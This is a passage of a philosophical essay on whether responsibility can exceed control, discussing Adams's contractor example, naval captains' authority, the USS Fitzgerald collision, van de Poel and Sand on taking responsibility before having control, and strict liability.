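Adams's main example is Ed, a building contractor who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed acts prudently, but an improbable combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather holds up his suppliers and subcontractors, and on 15 August the building is far from finished. He owes the college an apology and an explanation. Depending on the contract, he may also lose part of his fee, however good his explanation is. If he had finished on time, he would not have had to justify his efforts.

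The contract specifies a result because the college needs one. If two people each do half of a job and one fails, the other's work may be wasted. Adams says that "I'll do the best I can" is "not more than half a promise", since it warns the listener not to rely on it too heavily. Someone who makes a full promise undertakes to guard against bad luck and, if that fails, to repair the damage. Adams adds that such a promise would be foolish and irresponsible if the odds were heavily against keeping it.

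Ed's signature doesn't prove that the arrangement is fair, because people sometimes agree to unfair terms, so Adams looks for other reasons to think it fair. Ed chose the subcontractors, ordered the materials and scheduled the deliveries. Each decision carried a risk, though the risks may all have been reasonable. Adams says that Ed *owns* these risks, as an investor owns the risks of her investments, and therefore owns any bad outcome that results from them. Other people can tolerate Ed's freedom to run the project partly because he is ready to bear some of the cost when it goes wrong. A late building is also worth less to the college. Finally, Ed stood to profit from the project, and Adams, following the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, counts this as a reason for him to bear some of the losses.

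The subcontractors own some of the risks too. Ed's share is larger because he has the authority to coordinate the whole project, while each of them controls only a part.

Adams thinks people can also acquire responsibility for outcomes without a contract, by doing something dangerous, such as driving, by being in charge of something dangerous, or by belonging to a family or community. Parents have a duty to see that their children are fed, and the child's need makes this duty binding even on someone who never volunteered for it. In his most extreme example, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki when he was a young child in the United States and knew nothing about the plans. He still says "we" dropped them, and thinks he shares in his nation's responsibility. He had no control over the bombing, but he can do what this responsibility requires, which is only to accept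 a share of any collective burden, such as taxes, and to show humility towards the victims.

Ed's case is a less serious exception to the consistency rule than it first appears. When he signed, he had the authority to run the project and a good prospect of finishing it, and Adams would have thought his promise irresponsible otherwise. Adams accepts that bad luck later left Ed unable to finish on time, but holds that he still owned the outcome. This argument supports putting one person in charge of a whole result, and accepting that she will sometimes fail through no fault of her own, only if she has the freedom and means to pursue it.

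### Power over passengers

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas uses a ship's captain to argue that control creates responsibility. He says the captain is responsible for the passengers because their fate is in his hands. Jonas then imagines a millionaire passenger who owns a large part of the shipping company and could have the captain dismissed. During the voyage, the captain still has power over the ship. If he sails dangerously fast to please the millionaire, against his own better judgement, he acts irresponsibly, even if the millionaire later rewards him.

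Jonas's captain can't break the consistency rule, because his obligation extends only as far as his power. But Jonas's argument also applies to people on shore. Anyone who decides how many people a ship sails with, or how much training they have, has power over their safety and so an obligation to protect it.

### What the rules give a captain

International rules for merchant ships protect the power that Jonas had in mind. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires a shipping company to state clearly that the master, or captain, has overriding authority and responsibility for decisions about safety and pollution. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), neither the owner nor anyone else may prevent the master from taking a decision he judges necessary for safety. Jonas's millionaire would break this rule if he forced the captain to go faster.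 The rules raised the master's authority to match his heavy responsibilities.

The United States Navy also pairs responsibility with authority. Its regulations, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commanding Officer* (2002), make a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute", unless a competent authority relieves him of it or the regulations provide otherwise, and make his authority "commensurate" with that responsibility. He may delegate the execution of details to subordinates, but he remains responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. *The Commanding Officer* (2013) still uses the word "absolute".

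"Absolute" could mean that the captain is responsible even for what he couldn't prevent, or that his responsibility doesn't shrink when he delegates work. The sentence about delegation supports the second reading, which leaves open whether he can be responsible without being at fault. Either way, the regulations satisfy the half of the consistency rule that keeps responsibility within authority. But they don't guarantee that the crew will be large, rested or skilled enough. If the ship's effectiveness falls appreciably, the captain must report this to his superiors, but he remains responsible for the ship.

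Elsewhere in the same regulations, the Navy limits some of a captain's duties to what he is able to do. For example, he must not let foreign officials search his ship if he has the capacity to stop them. If he lacks the resources to comply with an environmental law, he must report that to his superior. The Navy attaches no such condition to his responsibility for the ship's safety.

Responsibility for a ship's safety does move when control moves. A captain bringing his ship into dry dock under its own power is fully responsible for its safety until the leading end reaches the sill of the dock and the ship is pointing straight in. The docking officer then takes charge until the dock has been pumped dry. When the ship leaves, the captain becomes responsible again once its last part clears the sill. The automated cars in the HAVEit project handed over control in much the same way, with responsibility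 passing at a definite moment.

Pilots, who know the local waters, are a harder case. On a US Navy ship, a pilot is normally "merely an adviser", and his presence does not relieve anyone of responsibility for navigation. The 2002 regulations make an exception for the Panama Canal, where the pilot controls the ship's movement, and they apply the same exception to the captain's responsibility for safe navigation.

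Many ports require merchant ships to take a pilot. The pilot then has the conduct of the ship, meaning he gives the steering and engine orders, while the master remains in command. Under the international standards for seafarers, the pilot's presence doesn't relieve the master of his duties for the ship's safety. In Britain, the Pilotage Act 1987 preserves the liability of the owner and master for damage the ship causes, even when the law required them to take a pilot.

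The master under compulsory pilotage doesn't choose the pilot and usually knows the channel less well. He is allowed to take back the conduct of the ship if he sees a mistake, but in a narrow channel he might see it too late, like the driver who is allowed to override her car's emergency braking but can't react in time. He can agree a plan with the pilot beforehand, watch the instruments, question an odd order and step in when the error is plain. If he is responsible for supervising the pilot in this way, his responsibility matches what he can do. If he is responsible for making sure the ship never runs aground, it may exceed what he can do.

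### The USS Fitzgerald

At about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off the coast of Japan, and seven of the destroyer's sailors died. The destroyer's captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his quarters when the ships collided, as Military Times reported in *Fitz CO's attorneys torch Navy brass for handling of case* (2018). Crew members had to pry open his door and found him clinging to the side of the ship.

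The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that looks for the causes of accidents and doesn't assign blame, reconstructed the night in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020). Benson was on the bridge all evening during helicopter and small boat operations, and he left at about 23:00. His standing orders required the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the bridge, to call him about any ship that would pass within three miles. That night he doubled how far the Fitzgerald could depart from its planned track before she had to call him. He told investigators that this would give her more room to avoid traffic and let him "get a little more sleep before the next day."

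At 00:33 she called him about a group of ships crossing ahead, and the destroyer passed behind them. She didn't call again, although more ships came within three miles. At about 01:08 she noticed two more on the radar, 12 miles away. Under the rules for preventing collisions, the Fitzgerald had to keep out of their way. When the nearer one, the ACX Crystal, was about four miles off, the radar predicted it would pass three-quarters of a mile behind the destroyer. That was well within Benson's limit for a call, but she decided to report it to him afterwards. A junior officer advised her to slow down, but she replied that this would make matters worse.

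The ship's log shows an order at 01:22 to turn ten degrees to the right, and eight minutes later the destroyer and the ACX Crystal collided. Investigators never found out why the order was given. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the destroyer would have passed about half a nautical mile ahead of the ACX Crystal if it had kept its old course.

The bridge also had help from the combat information center, a room inside the ship where sailors track nearby vessels. Several people there told investigators that no ship had been close enough to plot, but the ship's recordings showed many within the distances Benson had set. Some of the crew were very tired. The officer of the deck had been up since 04:00 the previous morning, apart from an hour's nap before her watch, and a sailor who operated a camera kept falling asleep until his supervisor made him stand.

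The NTSB found that the probable cause was the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action. It listed several contributing causes, including poor cooperation between the bridge and the combat information center, Benson's insufficient planning for a busy crossing, and the Navy's ineffective oversight of schedules, training and fatigue. It also found that Benson should have added a more experienced officer to the bridge team.

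The master of the ACX Crystal was also resting below. He had ordered the watch officer to call him if in doubt, or if unable to keep another ship from passing within a mile. The NTSB listed the watch officer's failings among the contributing causes, but not the master's absence from the bridge. It criticised Benson for how he had prepared for his own absence.

### Sanctions and the end of the prosecution

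In August 2017, Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin removed Benson from his post, along with the ship's second-in-command and its senior enlisted sailor. In *Seventh Fleet announces USS Fitzgerald accountability determinations* (2017), the U.S. 7th Fleet said Benson had "absolute accountability for the safe navigation" of the ship and attributed his removal to a loss of confidence in his ability to lead. Benson also went before Aucoin for a disciplinary hearing, which ProPublica describes in *Blame Over Justice*. Such hearings take the place of a trial.

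In January 2018, the Navy charged Benson and three other officers with offenses including negligent homicide. USNI News's *Navy Drops Homicide Charges* (2018) reported in June that Benson and Lieutenant Natalie Combs, who had been in charge of the combat information center, would instead face charges of negligently hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty resulting in death.

Neither case reached trial. According to USNI News's *Navy Set to Drop All Criminal Charges Against Fitzgerald CO, Junior Officer* (2019), a military judge disqualified the admiral overseeing Benson's case because his questions to other sailors showed that he already believed Benson was directly responsible for the collision. The Navy told the sailors' families that it could not continue because of legal problems. In April 2019 it withdrew the charges, and Navy Secretary Richard Spencer issued public letters of censure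 to Benson and Combs. The U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers* (2019) notes that both had already lost their posts and received non-judicial punishment.

| Person | Position at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cmdr. Bryce Benson | Captain, asleep in his quarters | Removed from command; non-judicial punishment; charges dropped; letter of censure |
| Cmdr. Sean Babbitt | Second-in-command, off the bridge since about 23:30 | Removed from his post |
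| Lt. j.g. Sarah Coppock | Officer of the deck, on the bridge | Pleaded guilty to one charge of dereliction of duty |
| Lt. Natalie Combs | In charge of the combat information center | Removed from her post; non-judicial punishment; charges dropped; letter of censure |
| Lt. Irian Woodley | Coordinated the tracking of nearby ships | Charges dropped; a board decided against discharging him |

Benson's lawyer, Justin Henderson, complained that the Navy kept insisting that captains "are strictly liable for all operational risks" but never tested the idea in court. He was speaking for his client, but no court did decide the question. The criminal charges and the letter of censure alleged particular faults. Spencer criticised Benson, for example, for going to his quarters and for not changing his orders to allow for a broken radar control. The Navy described Benson's accountability as absolute,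 but when it wanted to punish him it tried to show that he had done something wrong.

Adams's argument doesn't justify any of this punishment, since he leaves punishment out. The argument does fit what Benson accepted. In an 18-page reply to the censure, which Navy Times covered in *Here's the Fitzgerald CO's side of the story* (2019), Benson agreed that a captain should be "rightly held to account for every action" on board. But he denied that he had led badly, and wrote that he had never had the chance to argue in court that he acted reasonably.

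### Whether the captain breaks the rule

On one reading, Benson's responsibility was within his ability, because he could act through his crew, their training and his standing orders. He didn't need to be awake to keep the ship safe if qualified officers would call him when another ship came close. This had worked at 00:33. The NTSB thought that if the officer of the deck had followed his orders and called him again, he would probably have made her act, and the accident could have been averted. When her radar predicted that the ACX Crystal would pass too close, less than ten minutes remained before the collision, which was still enough time to wake him and turn or slow the ship.

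Before he went to bed, Benson also controlled things that affected the accident. The ship's operations officer told investigators that Benson had given final approval to the schedule, although destroyer squadron staff helped to plan it. He chose when to leave, and he could have asked his second-in-command to stay on the bridge.

The opposite reading starts from the fact that Benson had already given the order that would probably have saved the ship, and his officer of the deck disregarded it. Babbitt told investigators that he didn't trust her and thought her "below average", but he never told Benson, partly because he trusted the captain's judgement more than his own. Benson later called her performance "stellar". In hindsight, Benson should have put someone else beside her, but he couldn't have been expected to act on a doubt that nobody had shared with him.

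But Benson had other reasons to be careful. He told investigators that many of his officers were young and still working towards their qualifications, and that he hadn't been able to assess their abilities as a whole. An official American guide for mariners described the area as having heavy traffic and frequent collisions. Benson answered that the traffic was manageable, that everyone on watch was qualified, and that the team was among the most experienced in his squadron. The NTSB agrees that they were qualified and that the bridge met the Navy's staffing policy, so it and Benson disagree about whether meeting the policy was enough that night.

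Some of the risk came from decisions made by Benson's superiors. The Navy wanted 92 per cent of the ship's positions filled by people with the right experience and training, but on this voyage the figure was 88.1 per cent. Benson wrote that the Navy had postponed all of the ship's training and certification exercises for the foreseeable future in favour of operations. He had been in command for only 35 days, and he argued that few captains could judge the combined risk of too few sailors, missed training and deferred repairs across a whole fleet. He had an interest in saying so, but the NTSB independently listed the Navy's oversight as a contributing cause.

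The Fitzgerald is therefore a poor example of responsibility without control. Benson had considerable control over how the ship crossed the shipping lanes, much less over whether his officers obeyed him at a particular moment, and very little over how the fleet trained and staffed its ships. Under the consistency rule, he can be responsible for the crossing but not for the condition of the fleet. The Navy's regulations likewise make him responsible only for his own command.

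A clearer test is an imaginary captain who does everything well. He knows his crew, rests them, posts an excellent officer and leaves his deputy on the bridge, but the officer suddenly ignores a clear order and the ship hits a rock before anyone can intervene. The captain had a duty beforehand to keep the ship safe and good means of doing it, so the nested sets are satisfied. The clause that gives more responsibility afterwards to whoever had more control would put most of it on the officer. But under the Navy's regulations the captain was still responsible for the ship and would have to account for its loss.

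Adams can explain why, because he thinks several people can own the same risk. The captain chose the officer, just as Ed chose his subcontractors, and the passengers were counting on the captain, whoever was on watch. The clause is still a sensible guide to who deserves the most blame for the wreck, a question Adams doesn't try to answer.

### Trying, succeeding and repairing

A critic can accept Adams's judgement of Ed without accepting that Ed had a duty to succeed. Perhaps Ed had a duty to try to finish on time and another to compensate the college if he didn't. Both were within his power, so this account doesn't conflict with "ought implies can". It resembles Kittay's view that a carer is obliged only to try as best she can, but it adds a duty of repair.

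Suppose, though, that Ed was lazy and hardly supervised the work, but the weather was perfect, the subcontractors were excellent, and the dormitory was ready on 15 August. The college could complain if Ed's duty was to try, but not if it was to deliver a finished building. The duty to deliver seems right for a contract like Ed's, in which the college agreed to pay for a building and left the methods to him.

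A captain who gets drunk during a storm has failed in his duty even if the ship happens to reach port safely, and his passengers could rightly be furious. So a captain's role seems to include a duty to take care whether or not anything goes wrong, as well as responsibility for the result. The critic has identified one of the captain's duties but hasn't shown that it is the only one.

The critic can also ask what a duty to succeed adds once success has become impossible. By the second week of August Ed is like the woman whose bank collapsed, and can only warn the college, finish as soon as possible and pay what he owes. A duty to try and to repair seems to require the same things. Adams's best reply is that such a duty doesn't explain why Ed, rather than the college or a passing stranger, has to repair the damage. He says Ed was already in charge of the result, and paying for the delay is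 part of looking after it. The critic could reply that Ed promised to finish or to pay. That may explain Ed's duty, but parents make no such promise and still have to look after their children when things go wrong.

Repair is also a poor substitute for success when people die. No payment could undo the deaths on the Fitzgerald, so the families had reason to want a captain who aimed at their relatives' safety and would not be satisfied with a good effort. Adams thinks a responsible person has an aim of this kind, which only the actual result can satisfy. He takes from Thomas Nagel the case of a rescuer who accidentally drops someone from a twelfth-storey window while trying to save him from a fire. We expect the rescuer to feel terrible about his part in the death, in a way a witness would not, although he may have done nothing wrong. The critic can agree and still deny that the rescuer failed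 in any duty, as Kittay did about Levi. The case is better evidence of what people in such roles should care about than of what they are obliged to achieve.

### Unjust roles and weak consent

If responsibility binds people because others count on them, someone could make a person responsible by putting her in a position where others have to count on her. Adams accepts this in a disturbing case. Slaveholders have often made slaves look after their children, and Adams thinks such a carer may have a binding responsibility to the child, because the child needs her and the injustice among the adults doesn't remove that need. He adds that people who reject every responsibility tied to an unfair relationship may do more harm than good.

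Adams's argument doesn't require that the slaveholder have any right to the carer's work, which would be hard to accept. The carer may owe it to the child to keep him safe, while the man who enslaved her has no right to demand this or to punish her if she fails. One person's need can give another a duty to them without giving any authority to whoever arranged the situation.

Consent doesn't settle the matter either. A naval officer who accepts a command knows the responsibility is heavy, but he doesn't negotiate its terms as Ed could, and he can't know which exercises his superiors will later postpone. Adams denies that a signature makes an arrangement fair. For a captain, fairness depends a lot on whether his superiors have given him what he needs to run the ship safely, and whether they listen when he reports that they haven't.

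The sailors on the Fitzgerald counted on Benson to look after them with the ship and crew he had, and his responsibility to them didn't depend on whether the Navy had treated him fairly. His superiors could hold him to account for how he planned the crossing, but to the extent that their own staffing and training decisions had made it more dangerous, they had much less right to hold him responsible for the result.

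## Prospective responsibility for what is not yet under control

Some people take responsibility for a problem when they have neither the means nor the permission to solve it, unlike a naval captain, who has authority over a crew from the day he takes command. Van de Poel and Sand give Greta Thunberg, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King as examples, and remark that such people don't usually worry about how much they control when they commit themselves. They argue that taking responsibility in this way can be reasonable, because responsibility sometimes comes before control. If they are right, the consistency rule is wrong about some prospective duties, even if it is right about blame.

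### Seeing to it that something happens

Van de Poel and Sand take their account of what it means to "see to it" that something happens from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. He requires the responsible person at least to satisfy herself that some process is at work that will produce the result, to check from time to time that it is still working as she expects, and to change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to produce the result.

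A woman whose father needs treatment every Tuesday could drive him to the hospital, book a taxi or ask a neighbour. If she books a taxi, she should check that it comes, and find another way if the firm proves unreliable. If she forgets and a friend happens to give him a lift, he gets his treatment, but she hasn't seen to it. She can even rely on a natural process, in which case her job is to stop people from interfering with it.

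A captain who sleeps while a good officer keeps watch may be seeing to the ship's safety in this sense. On the Fitzgerald, Benson's process was a qualified watch with standing orders, and he checked it through the officer's calls. But from his cabin, he couldn't tell an officer who had no ships to report from one who had stopped reporting them.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a similar pattern in which people who delegate work to an AI agent set limits before it starts, inspect what it did, and revise the limits.

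### What others may assign to a person

Nobody can guarantee a result whatever happens, so van de Poel and Sand ask only for success under normal circumstances. They propose two conditions, as a first approximation, for rightly assigning a prospective responsibility to someone else:

1. She knows at least one feasible process that leads to the result.
2. She can supervise that process, by monitoring it and intervening where necessary, well enough to ensure that it runs and produces the result under normal circumstances.

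Their example is the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for the safety of its passengers. People expect her to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, tells them to drive safely, buys safe vehicles, and inspects and maintains them. They don't expect her to be able to prevent every accident. If passengers die in a storm or a terrorist attack that she could not have prevented, she may still have done everything her responsibility required. It also doesn't follow that making her responsible for passengers' safety was a mistake.

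Like Adams, van de Poel and Sand hold people responsible for more than their efforts. A director who works day and night but has no idea how to get brakes inspected doesn't meet their conditions. They disagree with Adams about abnormal circumstances, such as the strikes and bad weather that delayed Ed's dormitory. Adams thinks Ed still owned the result, whereas on van de Poel and Sand's account he could have fulfilled his responsibility even though the building was late.

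A lot therefore depends on what counts as normal, and van de Poel and Sand give no test for it. A snowstorm is normal on a mountain route in January. In a city that has had three attacks on buses in a year, another may no longer be abnormal, and then the director needs a plan for it. A company that could call every accident abnormal would have very little responsibility. As with a captain, the most sensible standard is probably what a person in the director's position should expect to face.

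The conditions are also weaker than Goodin's in one respect. Goodin wants the responsible person to replace a failing process, but van de Poel and Sand don't require her to have another available. If she always had another way of securing the result, she would in effect have regulative control. They think it is enough that she has guidance control over her supervision and that the passengers' safety depends on it.

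An assignment of responsibility can meet both conditions and still be unfair. The person who assigns the responsibility may lack the authority to do so, or fulfilling it may demand too great a sacrifice.

### Taking responsibility before having control

Van de Poel and Sand's main example is a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She knows that traffic lights, lower speed limits or speed bumps would help, but she can't introduce any of them. No one else could reasonably make her responsible for road safety, which is a job for civil servants or the city council. But suppose the council does nothing, and this upsets her so much that she takes responsibility herself. She can put up warnings, organise her neighbours or stand for the council.

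Van de Poel and Sand think it is reasonable for her to take this on under conditions like these:

- She reasonably believes that she knows, or can find out, at least one feasible process that would make the roads safe.
- There are actions by which she could monitor that process and intervene in it, and the result depends on those actions.
- She reasonably believes that she has guidance control over those actions, or can acquire it.

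The director must already be able to supervise, but the resident needs only a reasonable belief that she can get the control she needs in the not too distant future. Normally people fit someone's responsibilities to what she controls, but the resident has to fit her control to a responsibility she already has. She now has an obligation to see to it that the roads become safe and another to acquire the control she needs for that.

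They attribute the difference from blame to timing. A person can't acquire control over what she is to blame for, because it has already happened, but when she takes responsibility for something in the future, she may still have time to acquire control over it.

This explains how prospective responsibility can come before control, but not why other people shouldn't assign it in the same way. An employee who is assigned to run a factory has as much time to learn how as one who volunteers. The better reason is that acquiring control can take years of someone's evenings, which others have no general right to demand. The objection is much weaker if the employer pays for the training and gives the employee enough time.

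Some duties to acquire control don't seem to depend on volunteering. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, which is mainly about criminal law, Duff considers people who can't resist certain impulses but can otherwise reason and act normally. He thinks they have a responsibility to take what steps they can to deal with the impulses. Someone who can't stop himself from lighting fires could see a doctor and keep away from matches. If he doesn't, he may be derivatively responsible for what he later does, like Hart's drunken captain, but the duty is also about what he should do now.

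A US Navy captain's duty to report that his ship has become less effective is a modest duty of this kind, since reporting may be the only way he can get more sailors or training.

Van de Poel and Sand also find support for the reversal in how children grow up. Fischer and Ravizza think that a person acquires guidance control partly by learning to see her actions as her own and herself as a fair target of praise and blame. In this basic sense, taking responsibility comes before control even in ordinary cases. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that adults can keep extending their agency in a similar way. The comparison is rather loose, because a child takes ownership of movements she can already make, while the resident takes responsibility for a road she has no power to change.

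### The envoy to the Middle East

Alfano and Robichaud, in *Nudges and other moral technologies in the context of power*, use Jared Kushner as an example of someone who was allowed to take responsibility for things he was plainly not competent to handle. In 2017 Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and adviser, sought and received responsibility for resolving the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He was also to manage the American opioid epidemic and overhaul the federal bureaucracy.

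Van de Poel and Sand use the case to ask whether others can make a politician or diplomat responsible for solving the conflict when he doesn't yet have the control he would need. They think others can assign him the task, but that this gives him only a political or legal responsibility. It becomes a moral one if he voluntarily accepts it, or at least the task that goes with it.

The envoy's acceptance can't be enough by itself. He must also meet the conditions that applied to the resident, including a reasonable belief that some feasible process would lead to peace and that he could learn to steer it. Van de Poel and Sand agree that Kushner lacked the capability. An envoy who accepts without any such belief has made the kind of promise that Adams calls foolish and irresponsible. He should have refused, and he should now say so quickly, before others give up better plans because they are relying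 on his.

Accepting the task also seems too little to make him responsible for the whole result. Suppose a more careful envoy accepts the job from her government, saying that she will organise talks and keep both sides at the table but can't promise a settlement. It would be strange to conclude that she is morally responsible for bringing about peace. Her responsibility should extend as far as what she agreed to and could reasonably expect to achieve.

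Refusing a responsibility may have serious consequences. Alfano and Robichaud point out that how easily someone can say no depends on whether the assignment is an invitation, a request, a plea, a bribe, a threat or an order. In the most dictatorial communities, people must accept whatever the rulers assign. Van de Poel and Sand require that acceptance be voluntary but don't say how free it has to be.

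People can accept a responsibility even when refusing it would hurt them, or hardly anyone with a mortgage would accept anything at work. But if a minister tells a junior diplomat to mediate the conflict or lose her career, her agreement doesn't show that she was willing to spend years acquiring the control she lacks. The minister has little right to complain when she fails, but other people may still have a claim on her. If a village has stopped looking for another mediator because she said she would come, she owes it to the villagers to come or to warn them in time, whatever the minister did. It would help if she could state beforehand what she needs and give the task back if she doesn't get it. Alfano and Robichaud think people should review the responsibilities they have accepted and sometimes repudiate them.

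Alfano and Robichaud are also concerned about responsibility that people accept without noticing. Their main subject is nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and an employee who does nothing has tacitly accepted responsibility for looking after her savings. Nudges can help people, but Alfano and Robichaud warn that they can also leave people with more responsibility than they can manage. At least on van de Poel and Sand's conditions, this kind of tacit acceptance can't make someone responsible for what she doesn't yet control, because she would have to believe that she could acquire the control, and she hasn't thought about it.

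Taking responsibility can also fail when a person is able and willing but other people won't let her. Alfano and Robichaud describe a 2016 flight from Detroit to Minneapolis on which a passenger fell ill and a flight attendant asked for medical help. When Tamika Cross, a black doctor, raised her hand, the attendant told her to put it down because the crew were looking for "actual physicians". Alfano and Robichaud conclude that a community usually has a veto over who takes responsibility for what. Van de Poel and Sand's conditions don't mention permission, so they need something like the engineers' separate requirement of authority. The resident may organise her neighbours without asking anyone, but taking responsibility for the road doesn't entitle her to install speed bumps.

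### When to refrain and when to step forward

Van de Poel and Sand think that taking responsibility for something beyond one's control is usually praiseworthy but not required. They compare it to making a promise, which is neither good nor bad in itself. One shouldn't promise to do something wicked or impossible, and even a promise one could keep may be a bad idea if it would leave no time for existing obligations. If the resident is also caring for a sick child, a year of campaigning may be wrong for her however dangerous the road is.

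Control also brings new responsibilities. If the resident wins her seat, she will have to vote on many matters besides traffic. On a larger scale, geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, could give humanity the control it needs to look after the climate. Critics say it distracts from cutting emissions. Van de Poel and Sand worry that it may create new risks that nobody can control, and that efforts to control those risks may create others, some of them clearly unacceptable.

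There are also things that people shouldn't try to control, at least directly. One example is their own happiness, which Aristotle suggested may come only as a by-product of aiming at other things.

Sometimes, though, a person may have an obligation to take on a new responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand name three considerations that bear on this, drawing on the political philosopher David Miller:

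- *Seriousness and urgency.* The worse the situation, the stronger the demand that someone should deal with it.
- *Capability.* The demand is stronger on a person who has unique abilities to address the problem, or could acquire them. If there is a choice, it is better to pick someone who already has the control, as one would ask a doctor to treat an accident victim before asking a bystander to work out how.
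- *Connection.* A person may be partly to blame for the problem, or liable for it, or it may lie within her authority. Merely having helped to cause it is probably not enough, but it can count alongside the other considerations.

They don't say how to weigh these or how much is enough. In the resident's case, the roads may be dangerous, but the council has the authority and the engineers, so its obligation comes first. Hers is stronger the clearer it becomes that the council won't act, and if she is the only traffic engineer in the area. A newly appointed transport minister, by contrast, has authority over the dangerous roads from his first morning, though he may not yet have a plan or the staff to carry one out. Under the engineers' rule, his authority would exceed his ability, and it would be better to give him less authority until he could use it. On Van de Poel and Sand's view, his authority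 could be a reason for him to acquire the ability, which seems right if somebody has to be the minister.

### Whether "ought" still implies "can"

A defender of "ought implies can" can reply to the reversal that a person who must acquire control has to be able to acquire it. Van de Poel and Sand nearly concede this when they say that taking responsibility for what is beyond one's control presumes control over getting the control one needs. The resident can't make the road safe today, but nobody thinks she ought to. She ought to make it safe within a few years, say, and she can do that through a petition and an election.

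This reply succeeds, so the reversal doesn't refute "ought implies can". But the reversal conflicts with the consistency rule if the rule applies from the moment someone becomes responsible. On the day the resident takes responsibility for the road, she can't make it safe and isn't allowed to change it, so her responsibility exceeds both her ability and her authority. An engineer could save the rule by counting abilities that a person might acquire, but the rule would then need a deadline, as it does for help from other people. The deadline could be the date the result is due.

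One part of van de Poel and Sand's account is harder to reconcile with "ought implies can". They require only a reasonable belief that one can acquire control, and such a belief can be false. Suppose the resident reasonably believes she can win the seat, but she will lose whatever she does and has no other way to change the road. If "ought" implies "can", she never had an obligation to make it safe, though she had good reason to think she did. Van de Poel and Sand could accept this, since their conditions concern when it is reasonable to take responsibility. Until the votes are counted, she should act the same way whether or not she has the obligation.

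They treat a responsibility to try as a related but separate idea. Nobody can predict whether humanity will get climate change under control, but wholehearted efforts improve the chances and often encourage others to join in. When doctors have no way of saving a patient, however, it is unreasonable for them to keep trying.

The aim of safe roads guides the resident before she has control of the road, because it tells her which control to seek and when she may stop. A critic could say that she is at first responsible only for acquiring control, and becomes responsible for the road when she has it, which would keep her within the consistency rule at every stage. But a responsibility only for acquiring control would give the wrong result in two cases. If the council installs speed bumps while she is still campaigning, she can withdraw from the election with a clear conscience, though she has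 not acquired control. If she wins the seat and then loses interest in traffic, she has acquired control but abandoned what she took on.

### What others may later ask

Duff holds that a person's prospective responsibilities partly determine, and so limit, her retrospective ones. His example is a parent whose child plays truant. Others may call her to answer for the child's absence only insofar as she was responsible beforehand for ensuring that he went to school.

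On this principle, the resident changes her position when she takes responsibility for the road. Before that, her neighbours had no more reason to question her about an accident than to question anyone else in the street. Afterwards they can ask her what she did about the junction. Duff distinguishes being responsible from being liable or to blame, so the resident may have a good answer. If her responsibility was to see to it that the road became safe, they would naturally ask whether she had a workable plan, whether she checked on it, and what she did when the council rejected it.

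The principle also limits responsibility. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, as Duff reads it, the Samaritan had to help the injured man he came across but had no duty to look for people in need, so nobody could ask him to answer for failing to help victims on other roads. Duff adds that many people would now dispute so narrow a view of what we owe to strangers in serious need. If they are right that people should sometimes go looking, then people can be asked to answer for more.

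A bad assignment of responsibility can lead to an unfair judgment later. English law makes parents responsible for their children's attendance at school, and a parent can't defend herself by showing that she told her son to go and punished him for staying away. Duff asks whether the law should be so strict. Van de Poel and Sand's conditions suggest that the answer may depend on the child. The parent of a seven-year-old can normally take him to the gate and see him go in, but the parent of a fifteen-year-old who walks out at ten o'clock may know of no way to keep him there. In that case, the law should require something different of her beforehand, such as working with the school to get him back.

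## Strict liability for harm that could not be prevented

A parent whose fifteen-year-old keeps walking out of school may face a penalty for absences that she can't prevent. Lawyers call liability *strict* when it holds without fault. Criminal courts sometimes impose it, but it is more familiar in civil law, where the liable person has to pay for damage but is not punished.

| Kind of liability | Who is liable | Example |
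|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone who caused harm by failing to take reasonable care | A driver hits a cyclist while reading a message |
| Strict liability | Someone who caused harm, or owned what caused it, even if she took reasonable care | A farmer's chemical tank leaks into a neighbour's well, although she inspected it properly |
| Vicarious liability | Someone who has a certain relationship with the person who did wrong | A bakery pays for a car that its delivery driver carelessly hit |
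| Absolute liability | Anyone who did the forbidden thing, even if she can show that she was free of fault | A motorist breaks the speed limit because his speedometer is faulty |

The bakery's vicarious liability is strict because it is liable for its driver's negligence even if it trained him well. Strict liability allows some defences, whereas absolute liability allows few or none. In many places, for example, a strictly liable farmer wouldn't have to pay if a saboteur had drilled through her tank. Courts don't use the two terms uniformly, and in Canadian criminal law "strict" has a narrower meaning.

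### Gains and losses from the same risk

Nagel wrote that strict liability may have its legal uses but "seems irrational as a moral position". Honoré argues, in a passage that Adams quotes, that it can be fair for the person who will enjoy the benefits of an uncertain situation to bear its losses too, if he has some control over the situation or chose to enter it. Honoré calls this risk-distributive justice. If the farmer keeps the profit from her crops but leaves her neighbour with the poisoned well, she is in effect betting with him on the terms "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose".

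Honoré also describes a driver who runs over a pedestrian who darted into the road, in an accident that was entirely the pedestrian's fault. The driver must still stop, send for an ambulance and help in the meantime, just because he has hurt someone. His responsibility is smaller than if he had been at fault, and in some legal systems it may be only moral. Adams agrees, and thinks this duty extends the responsibility the driver already had to protect people from his driving. The driver can do everything it requires, although he couldn't have prevented the collision.

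If responsibility for an accident always required the power to avoid it, negligence liability would be hard to justify too. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study, which Honoré had also used. The study estimated that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., one with no accident in the previous five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes. No driver can avoid every such error, even if each one may be avoidable on its own. One of them may eventually hurt somebody, and a court could then find a normally careful person negligent.

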